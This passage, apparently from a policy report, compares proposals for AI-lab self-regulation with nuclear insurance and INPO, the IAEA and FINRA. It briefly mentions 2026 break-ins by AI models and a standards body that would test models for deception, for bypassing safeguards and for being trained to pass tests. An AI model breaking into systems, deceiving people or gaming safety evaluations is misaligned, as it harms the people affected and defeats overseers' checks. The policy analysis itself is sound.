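| Labs sign an agreement to stop | Possibly illegal per se | A defence, if safety is the exclusive purpose and the labs give notice first |
| Each lab signs with the same auditor, whose findings stop them all | Easier to defend, but still risky | Probably the same defence |
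| A law orders labs to stop | Lawful | No change |

### What an exemption would add, and what it could hide

The bill would give labs a defence in court but would not prevent lawsuits. To use it, labs would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market group, has instead asked the federal antitrust agencies to create safe harbours through new guidelines. That would be quicker, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue.

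Besides safety, the bill aims to keep hostile states from stealing or copying American models, which is the first risk it lists. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues for an exemption largely because American labs do not work together to stop Chinese competitors from doing this.

The bill forbids labs to use information sharing as a cover for fixing prices, dividing markets or boycotting anyone, but this prohibition does not apply to the clause on agreed delays. Labs could hardly defend an open agreement on prices as a delay, but a delay can keep prices up by itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab earns $1 billion a month and that a competitor's new model would force it to cut prices by 20 percent. If all the labs postpone their new models for three months, and the lab keeps the same customers, it saves $600 million, whether or not the models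 were dangerous.

The labs would have to tell the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division about the risk and the planned restriction before it began. They would not need approval, and the public could not see the notice. The bill sets no limit on how long a pause may last, but the attorney general could ask a court to stop one that was likely to increase the overall danger. By contrast, the 1921 telephone law required the ICC to approve each merger beforehand, and even that requirement did little to restrain AT&T.

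Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a statute requiring labs to stop at defined levels of danger, but considers one unlikely soon. Officials would then decide when work stopped and resumed, and competitors would not have to negotiate with each other. Under the 2026 accord, signatories meet regularly to agree on standards, so they will be tempted to make agreements on matters beyond safety with or without an exemption.

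### One network and many models

Vail's best argument does not apply to AI models, because they do not depend on a single physical network. A company can use both Claude and ChatGPT on the same computer, and neither becomes much less useful if the company's suppliers prefer the other. A second lab also does not have to run another wire to every house. Customers therefore have little to gain from having a single AI provider.

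The cost of training could still reduce the number of labs. Felstead cites a RAND study that found some characteristics of a natural monopoly in the market for the large models on which other AI products depend. If only one or two companies could afford to compete, they might ask for protection by arguing, much as Vail did, that duplication wastes money. But Vail offered to let the state limit AT&T's profits in return. The leading labs' proposals for testing, audits and incident reports contain no such limit.

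## Nuclear power: public insurance and industry self-policing

Unlike AT&T, which offered to let the government limit its profits, the nuclear power industry asked the government to limit its liability, meaning the damages it would owe the public after an accident. Congress agreed in 1957. After a serious accident in 1979, the nuclear companies set up their own inspection body.

### A government in search of an industry

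The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the US government a near monopoly on nuclear technology, which a new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) managed with weapons as the priority. In 1954 a second Atomic Energy Act let private companies build reactors and told the AEC to encourage them. Walker and Wellock (2010) explain in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* that officials saw no urgent need for the electricity, but feared that Britain or, worse, the Soviet Union would develop civilian nuclear power first and win over countries short of energy.

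Electricity companies were interested but cautious, because a nuclear plant would cost much more than one burning fossil fuels and would not make quick profits. In January 1955 the AEC offered to do research for them in its own laboratories, subsidise some of their own research, and lend them nuclear fuel free for seven years. By August five companies or groups had announced plans for plants, two of them without government help. Many Democrats in Congress wanted faster progress, and in 1956 they narrowly failed to pass a bill requiring the AEC to build six reactors itself.

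The 1954 Act also made the AEC responsible for safety, and the pressure to show progress influenced its decisions. In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build an advanced reactor within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside experts reported that they had too little information to say it could run there without danger to the public. The AEC refused to show their report to Michigan's governor and issued a conditional permit by three votes to one. One commissioner explained that waiting for reasonable assurance of safety "might delay a very important program." The utilities still had to answer the experts' questions before operating the reactor.

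### The Price-Anderson Act

Companies also wanted more insurance than they could buy. Private insurers offered up to $60 million per reactor, far more than any other American industry could get. But a study for the AEC in March 1957 estimated that the worst accident it considered could cause $7 billion in property damage. The chairman of Consolidated Edison, which was building a plant near New York City, said the company would not load the fuel until the insurance problem was solved. A General Electric manager told Congress that his company would stop work on a plant in Illinois unless Congress passed insurance legislation.

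Senator Clinton Anderson and Representative Melvin Price proposed that the government cover another $500 million. The AEC at first opposed any fixed figure because nobody could reliably estimate the damage. According to Walker and Wellock, Anderson chose $500 million rather arbitrarily because he didn't want to give the industry a "blank check". The Price-Anderson Act capped liability for any one accident at $560 million, the sum of the two amounts. Congress could vote more money for victims but did not have to.

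Anderson also used the bill to improve safety regulation. After the dispute over the reactor near Detroit, he added clauses that gave the expert committee a legal basis, made its reports on licence applications public and required a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC disliked all three but accepted them because it wanted the insurance.

The law passed, so nobody found out whether General Electric and Consolidated Edison would have carried out their threats. But they asked for specific help and made their investment depend on it, as one would expect of companies that want the state to bear a risk.

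### Who pays after an accident

In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's $500 million by making reactor owners insure each other. If an accident costs more than private insurance covers, the owners must split the excess equally among all their reactors, up to a limit. The total they could have to pay grew as more reactors opened. By November 1982 it had replaced the government's money for large plants, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021).

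The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the AEC's safety work in 1975. Its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts current private cover at $500 million per site. If damages exceed that, the owners of 95 reactors would pay up to $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion in total, plus a surcharge of up to 5 percent if needed. After that, Congress must consider further help but has not promised a particular sum.

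The table applies the 1957 rules to the AEC study's $7 billion accident, and today's rules to two other accidents. The larger of those two, at $56.8 billion, is the highest estimate of off-site economic damage that Arceneaux and colleagues found in American plant owners' own risk assessments.

| Who pays | $7 billion accident, 1957 rules | $10 billion accident, 2025 rules | $56.8 billion accident, 2025 rules |
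|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurers | $60 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| All reactor owners together | nothing | $9.5 billion | about $15.8 billion |
| Federal government | $500 million | nothing | nothing |
| Victims, unless Congress acts | $6.4 billion | nothing | about $40.5 billion |

In the $10 billion accident, the owners' bill for each reactor is

($10 billion − $0.5 billion) ÷ 95 = $100 million.

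A company with one reactor pays this amount whether the accident happened at its own plant or another company's. The money might arrive slowly, because owners owe at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). At that rate they would take just over four years to cover the $10 billion accident and more than six to pay the maximum.

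The one major accident so far, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, cost much less. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, and eventually spent about $71 million on claims and legal costs. Cleaning up the plant cost another $973 million, which Price-Anderson does not cover.

### A necessary start or a lasting subsidy

Defenders of the Act can point out that it has cost taxpayers almost nothing, while private cover has grown from $60 million to $500 million. Power companies and their suppliers have told Congress that without a limit on liability, they would probably leave the industry. The Act also guarantees victims a pool of money, and since 1966 they have not had to prove fault if the accident is serious enough.

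But a cap is valuable to companies even if no accident happens, because without it they would have to insure against the larger loss or risk bankruptcy. Suppose that American reactors together had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing the $56.8 billion accident. The uncovered $40.5 billion would then cost victims or taxpayers an average of $40.5 million a year, or about $430,000 for each of the 94 operating reactors. That is substantial compared with the $1.1 million average premium for a site with one reactor. If the chance were 1 in 100,000, the subsidy would be only about $4,300 per reactor. Nobody knows the true probability well enough to settle the argument, and the damage could be larger than in this example, as it was in the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which cost more than $200 billion.

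The government's $500 million turned out to be temporary help for a new industry, at least for large reactors, but the cap has lasted much longer. In 2021 the NRC recommended extending the Act for ten years instead of the usual 20, mainly because new types of reactor were on the way, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021). Congress extended it to the end of 2065, 108 years after it was passed.

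### Hostages of each other

The Three Mile Island accident hurt the reputation of every nuclear company. Utilities responded by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They incorporated it in 1979, before the president's commission on the accident issued its final report, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, because another accident at any plant could turn the public against the whole industry. The blogger Jack Devanney also points to a financial reason, because the Price-Anderson Act had made the owners each other's insurers.

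*Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026) reports that INPO has about 300 staff and borrows another 60 people from the industry. Its inspectors, who include staff from other companies' plants, visit each site and measure it against standards that go beyond the law. They record each shortcoming and its causes, then work with the plant to fix the problems. INPO also collects the same performance data from every plant, so a company can see where it lags behind other plants.

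A presentation by James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists numerical grades, confidentiality, industry pressure and insurance rates among the ways INPO holds plants to account. Confidentiality may make plant staff more willing to admit mistakes, but it also prevents the public from checking whether the grades are fair. The chief executives of member companies sit on INPO's board and meet at an annual conference. According to Rees, they learn there which plants did well and badly, which embarrasses executives with poor plants in front of their peers.

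Insurance adds financial pressure. Insurers use INPO's practices when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each site, and only one insurer sells it, so a company that this insurer turned away could not buy it elsewhere.

Still, peer pressure sometimes fails without a public authority behind it. Rees describes how INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the owner's board, and the company soon replaced its top executives. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered a body like INPO for offshore drilling. Claims Journal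 (2010) reported that the commission's co-chairman wanted such a body in addition to strong federal regulation.

The NRC relies on INPO directly for one task, accrediting training programmes. Every six years, a five-person panel with at least three members from outside the utilities decides whether to renew a programme's accreditation. The NRC reviews the process each year.

### Did INPO make plants safer?

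American plants have improved greatly since 1979. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, based on a talk by Ellis, reports that a typical reactor produced about 63 percent of its maximum output in the 1980s and about 91 percent later. Automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor to none. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million today. At that price, seven shutdowns a year would cost $70 million per reactor, so companies had a strong commercial reason to prevent them.

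Camacho also cites a 1998 MIT modelling study that found INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. But the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and competition in electricity markets later rewarded reliable plants. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members, as King and Lenox did for the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. INPO probably contributed to the improvement, but the size of its contribution is unknown.

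The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's reviews are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". He has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify reducing public inspections. If INPO needs a strong regulator behind it, as Peach Bottom suggests, fewer inspections could weaken INPO's oversight as well as the NRC's. New companies are also less willing to join INPO. Only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors belonged to INPO's supplier programme in April 2026.

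AI labs share some of the utilities' problem, since the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026 led to calls for rules on all labs. But in 1979 most utilities sold electricity in their own territories and lost little by telling each other about their mistakes. AI labs compete for the same customers, and an inspector on loan from one lab could learn another's secrets. No law makes one lab pay for a disaster that another causes.

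### Altman's proposal for an international body

Sam Altman's favourite nuclear comparison is with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear energy and check that countries don't divert it to weapons. In May 2023 he and two other OpenAI founders wrote that the most advanced AI would probably need "something like an IAEA", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*. They wanted an authority that could inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power.

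Altman repeated the idea at a summit in India in February 2026 and stressed that such a body must react quickly (Hindustan Times, *Couple of years away from superintelligence*). In May, OpenAI's Chris Lehane suggested building one by linking CAISI with similar institutes abroad. He thought it could include China (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China*, 2026). AI executives then discussed an international forum with heads of state at the G7 summit in June (Semafor, *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models*, 2026).

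Altman set out his version in the Financial Times on July 1. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes him as proposing a "US-led international forum" of governments, independent experts and others. The forum would set standards, assess what models can do and how dangerous they are, and share the technology with countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". Altman hoped it would restrain labs whose commercial interests might lead to "unsafe racing".

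The offer resembles the original nuclear bargain, in which countries accepted inspection in exchange for help with civilian nuclear power. It would also suit OpenAI, because American labs would supply much of the technology and the United States would lead the body that set the conditions. Altman has made the comparison since 2023, so he didn't invent it to escape the government's demands in the summer of 2026. But OpenAI gives up nothing until governments agree, and White House officials have previously rejected global governance of AI.

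In October Altman told employees that he preferred a future with an IAEA-style body to two others, one of which was domination by a single company, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*. He also reportedly said that OpenAI must not lose ground to its competitors. If the report is right, he wants limits on the race but does not want OpenAI to slow down alone.

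### What inspectors could check

The IAEA has less power than the comparison may suggest. Its safety standards are mostly advice, and national regulators decide whether a reactor may run. Its stronger powers concern nuclear weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without such weapons must declare their nuclear material. Inspectors measure it, seal containers, install cameras and compare the results with the country's records. If they find a violation, the agency can report the country to the United Nations Security Council but cannot punish it. North Korea, for example, expelled the inspectors and built nuclear weapons.

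The treaty also doesn't require the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, to accept these inspections. They choose which civilian sites to open to inspectors. An AI agency that treated leading countries the same way would have no right to inspect most frontier labs. OpenAI's 2023 proposal was stronger because it applied to any project above the threshold.

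| | IAEA | A similar agency for AI |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors could count | Uranium and plutonium | Advanced chips and how long they run |
| Possible signs of cheating | Missing material, broken seals | Undeclared data centres, gaps in usage records |
| What they might miss | Secret sites | Secret sites, copied models, abilities that tests don't reveal |

Nuclear material is physical, so when someone steals it, it is missing from where it was kept. A trained AI model is a file, which a thief can copy without removing the original. Chips are easier to count, but the same chips can be used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions, and the two uses look much the same from outside.

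For example, suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, roughly the estimate for the first phase of Stargate UAE, and each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. To reach the American threshold of 10^26 operations, it would need

10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. With only a tenth of its chips, it could do the same in under ten months while the rest served customers. Inspectors would therefore need reliable records of what the chips had done, and they would have to test the finished models as well. Labs and governments may resist both, because the records could reveal trade secrets and military work.

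### Limits on liability for AI

A cap on AI liability would shift losses from a lab to the people its models harmed. The loan "backstop" that OpenAI disowned in 2025 would instead have shifted lenders' losses to taxpayers. When Lehane called for mandatory national rules on OpenAI's behalf in September 2026, he did not ask for a liability cap, but some politicians have shown interest in one. In 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a bill to protect AI developers from certain lawsuits over professionals' use of their products, if they published information about how their models work.

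Congress could copy the part of Price-Anderson that makes companies pay for each other's accidents. If an accident caused $10 billion in losses, insurers covered the first $500 million, and five labs split the rest equally, each lab would owe $1.9 billion, or 19 times what a nuclear operator would owe per reactor. That would give the labs a strong reason to inspect each other, but also a reason to keep out newcomers, whose accidents they would have to pay for.

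The labs need a liability cap less than the nuclear companies did in 1957, because they have already built and sold their products without one. If they ask for one, Congress can demand something in return, as Anderson did when he required public hearings and published safety reports.

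## Finance: private rule-making under public supervision

Almost every American firm that sells securities to the public must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that a federal agency supervises. FINRA can fine or expel its members, so it is much stronger than INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body, which has no legal power to close a plant. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body similar to FINRA for AI.

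### Bankers, the stock exchange and FTX

In October 1907 depositors rushed to withdraw their money from New York's trust companies, and the United States had no central bank to lend to these companies. The banker J. P. Morgan organised a rescue instead. Three years later several leading bankers met secretly with Senator Nelson Aldrich on Jekyll Island, Georgia, to design a central reserve institution. Under their plan, banks would have chosen most of its directors.

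Congress kept much of the design but changed who was in charge. Under the Federal Reserve Act of December 1913, banks elected six of the nine directors of each regional reserve bank, while government officials and presidential appointees filled the supervising board in Washington. Bankers asked President Wilson for seats on that board, but he gave them only an advisory council. The American Bankers Association opposed the bill, although the law gave banks a lender that could supply cash in a crisis, with the government having the final say over it. Thousands of banks still failed in the early 1930s.

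The New York Stock Exchange wanted no federal regulator. Its president, Richard Whitney, led the campaign against the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and argued that the exchange could police itself. He lost, but Congress softened the bill. An early version would have stopped most brokers from also trading for themselves, and the final Act only ordered a study of the question. Exchanges had to register with a new agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but went on writing and enforcing rules for their own members. In 1938 Whitney went to prison for embezzling from victims including a fund for the families of dead exchange members.

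Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, lobbied for regulation in 2022 and supported a Senate bill that would have put trading in bitcoin and similar assets under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a smaller agency than the SEC. FTX already owned a company that the agency had licensed. Some of its competitors were exchanges that run on software with no company behind them, and supporters of these exchanges feared that they could not comply. The bill therefore suited a firm that wanted to raise its rivals' costs.

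But the bill would also have required exchanges to keep customers' money separate from their own, which FTX was not doing. FTX collapsed that November with about $8 billion of customers' money missing, and the bill died. Days after the collapse, Bankman-Fried told a Vox reporter that his support for regulation had been "just PR". FTX had gained access to legislators and a reputation for responsibility without having to obey the rules it asked for, and its customers waited years for repayment.

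### How FINRA works

By 1938 the SEC could supervise the exchanges, but thousands of brokers traded outside them. Congress passed the Maloney Act that year to let these brokers form associations that would regulate their members under SEC supervision. The National Association of Securities Dealers registered in 1939. Joining was legally voluntary, but members could deny outsiders the discounts they gave each other, so a firm that stayed out lost business. Congress made membership compulsory for most firms in 1983, and in 2007 the association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to become FINRA.

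FINRA has about 3,200 member firms and 630,000 registered individuals, according to FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). Members pay fees based on their revenue, trading volume and number of registered staff. In 2025 FINRA carried out 970 routine examinations, about three for every ten firms, and more than 6,500 examinations or investigations prompted by a specific concern. It barred 187 people from the industry and expelled one firm.

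FINRA also imposed $74.2 million in fines, according to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. The annual report's figure is $77.6 million because it includes $3.4 million in illicit gains that offenders had to give up. FINRA keeps fines out of its operating budget and does not base staff pay on them, so its employees have no financial reason to punish a firm unfairly.

The SEC can overrule FINRA. It reviews FINRA's rules, inspects its work and hears appeals from firms and brokers, who can then go to federal court. FINRA must also file changes to its fees with the SEC, which publishes them for comment.

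Such a system needs a large staff. FINRA had about 3,700 employees at the end of 2025, and its *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) projects operating expenses of $1.22 billion for 2026, which taxpayers do not fund. That amount is roughly 80 times the budget of CAISI, the federal office that tests AI models.

### Why an industry body enforces more under threat

In *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight*, Peter DeMarzo, Michael Fishman and Kathleen Hagerty (2005) modelled an industry body responsible for catching members that cheat their customers. They assumed that the body serves its members and found that it would investigate less often than customers would like. In their model, even honest members gain from weak enforcement.

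A simplified example shows why. Suppose a broker can steal *G* from a customer, and an investigation, which happens with probability *p*, would cost a thief both the stolen money and the fee *F*. A thief keeps *F* + *G* only if nobody investigates. The broker therefore stays honest if

*F* ≥ (1 − *p*) × (*F* + *G*), or *F* ≥ *G* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*.

If a broker could steal $100 from a customer and has a 50 percent chance of being investigated, the customer must pay the broker at least $100 to make honesty worthwhile. If the chance rises to 80 percent, $25 is enough. Brokers can't compete by charging less than that, because customers would have good reason to distrust a cheaper broker. The industry body therefore keeps fees high by investigating rarely, even if its members compete and nobody steals.

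A government that can investigate for itself limits this profit. Suppose stepping in would raise the chance of investigation to 80 percent but is expensive, so the government leaves the industry alone as long as the industry's own rate is at least 70 percent. The industry body will then choose 70 percent, and the minimum fee falls to about $43, which is worse for brokers than $100 but better than $25. DeMarzo and colleagues found that the industry body enforces just enough to keep the government from acting, much as a company may volunteer just enough to prevent a law. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC in the late 1930s, similarly compared the government's power to a loaded shotgun kept behind the door.

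If this is right, FINRA will enforce its rules less strictly when the federal government does the same. FINRA's disciplinary actions fell from 552 in 2024 to 431 in 2025, according to a law firm's count reported in InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026), which links the fall to the Trump administration's lighter approach to regulation. But the number of cases has been falling for a decade, and total fines rose by about $12 million in 2025. FINRA also lost about 500 of its 4,200 employees that year, mostly through a buyout programme and a reorganisation.

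Other evidence that FINRA is too lenient comes largely from its critics. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Brad Bennett, FINRA's former enforcement chief, thinks its fines are so low that some large brokerages would rather pay one occasionally than pay for compliance. SLCG, a consulting firm, found that FINRA labeled no brokerages "restricted" in the first year it could use the label to warn investors, though SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it has an interest in finding misconduct, but it based its analysis on public information.

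In 2025, FINRA's board approved $150 million in fee rebates to the member firms FINRA regulates, about twice what FINRA imposed in fines. The money came from higher fee income than FINRA had expected, and it already had large reserves, but it also cut its staff that year.

### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 14, 2026) proposed a US standards body, funded mostly by the industry and "much like" FINRA. The body would set benchmarks, and any model that scored above a threshold on them would count as frontier-class. American state laws use computing power instead. A benchmark threshold would also cover a model that reached the same abilities with less training.

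The body would test these models for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs that they deceive people or try to bypass safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help where national security was involved. The AI labs would help design the tests at first, but Hassabis wants the body to eventually write its own and keep them secret, so that developers can't train models to pass them. He would also let the body coordinate a slowdown among the AI labs if the danger became serious enough. Federal supervision might give such a slowdown a better legal basis than a private agreement between competitors would have.

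Labs would at first submit models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Because 30 days is a maximum, a lab could submit a model the day before launch and still take part. Once the tests proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for almost every firm that sells securities to the public | Voluntary at first; later a condition of releasing a frontier model in the US |
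| Board | Public members outnumber industry members | Independent technical experts, reportedly in the majority, alongside open-source representatives |
| Penalties | Fines, suspensions, expulsion | No fines; later, a model that fails stays off the US market |
| Public review | The SEC reviews rules and hears appeals | "Federally overseen", with no agency or appeal process specified |

The final stage would in one respect be stricter than FINRA, which doesn't test every product before a broker can sell it. But the first stage would lack the compulsion that makes FINRA work. A broker that refuses an examination can lose its right to do business, while a lab could withhold a model from testing without a comparable penalty. FINRA also has thousands of members, so it can survive losing one. An AI body might depend on five or six companies for most of its money, and any of them could leave while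 membership was voluntary.

A further weakness follows from the model of DeMarzo and colleagues, in which an industry body works hardest when the government is ready to take over. This administration has repeatedly rejected compulsory rules. The export controls on Anthropic's Fable showed that it can act suddenly, but occasional emergency orders are a poor substitute for an agency that reviews every decision. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Kahn quotes, said he understood the practical case for a voluntary start but wanted a precise plan for making the system mandatory.

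Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare industry funding to the credit-rating system before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies that issued bonds paid for their own ratings. They would let labs pay for shared testing equipment but would not let industry money influence how "safe" is defined. They would also tie each lab's funding to guaranteed access to its models, including those it uses only internally, so that no lab could quietly withdraw either one. Their proposal also addresses another difference from finance, which is that a body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies.

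The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI praised Hassabis's plan within days. Bloomberg then reported that the administration was considering a similar watchdog (*US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, reprinted in Claims Journal, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the administration's plan, under which the SEC would supervise the new body. But the SEC's existing powers concern securities markets, so Congress would probably have to pass a law before the SEC could make AI labs join.

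Hassabis wanted the body to be running "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI said in mid-September it was working on a standards body with the other two companies. But two weeks later the White House accord let each company hire its own auditor, a weaker arrangement than one body testing them all. California's new process for validating auditors would help only with the auditors' quality. In October Bessent was urging the industry to police itself.

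Hassabis gave up running Google's AI efforts in August but still chairs Google DeepMind and intends to spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). That makes his interest in regulation look more sincere, though the regulatory plan would also benefit Google by replacing sudden government orders with a predictable test.

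### Would it entrench the leading labs?

In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) accepts that self-regulatory bodies could help regulate AI but says they should not replace public oversight. He warns against a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has similarly warned companies against using safety fears to lobby for rules that create an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

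Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, such as those from most start-ups and universities. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* considers that enough to avoid the charge of regulatory capture. That is a fair conclusion for small companies that build products on existing models. But the exemption depends on what a model can do, whereas California's and New York's largest duties also depend on a company's revenue. A start-up whose model became good enough to compete with Google's would therefore lose its exemption, even if it had few customers, and would face tests that its competitors had helped to write.

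The safety reason for covering that start-up is that a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a small company makes it. The same reasoning applies to Chinese developers, and Hassabis wants the rules to cover frontier models from any country. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* points out that he doesn't explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit to testing. The body could keep their models off the American market, but anyone can download an open-weight model from a foreign website.

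An AI body could reduce the burden on small labs by charging firms partly according to their revenue, as FINRA does. Even with lower fees, a start-up could run short of money while it waited for its test results, so the body would also need a deadline for its decisions, as the aviation regulator had in 1926.
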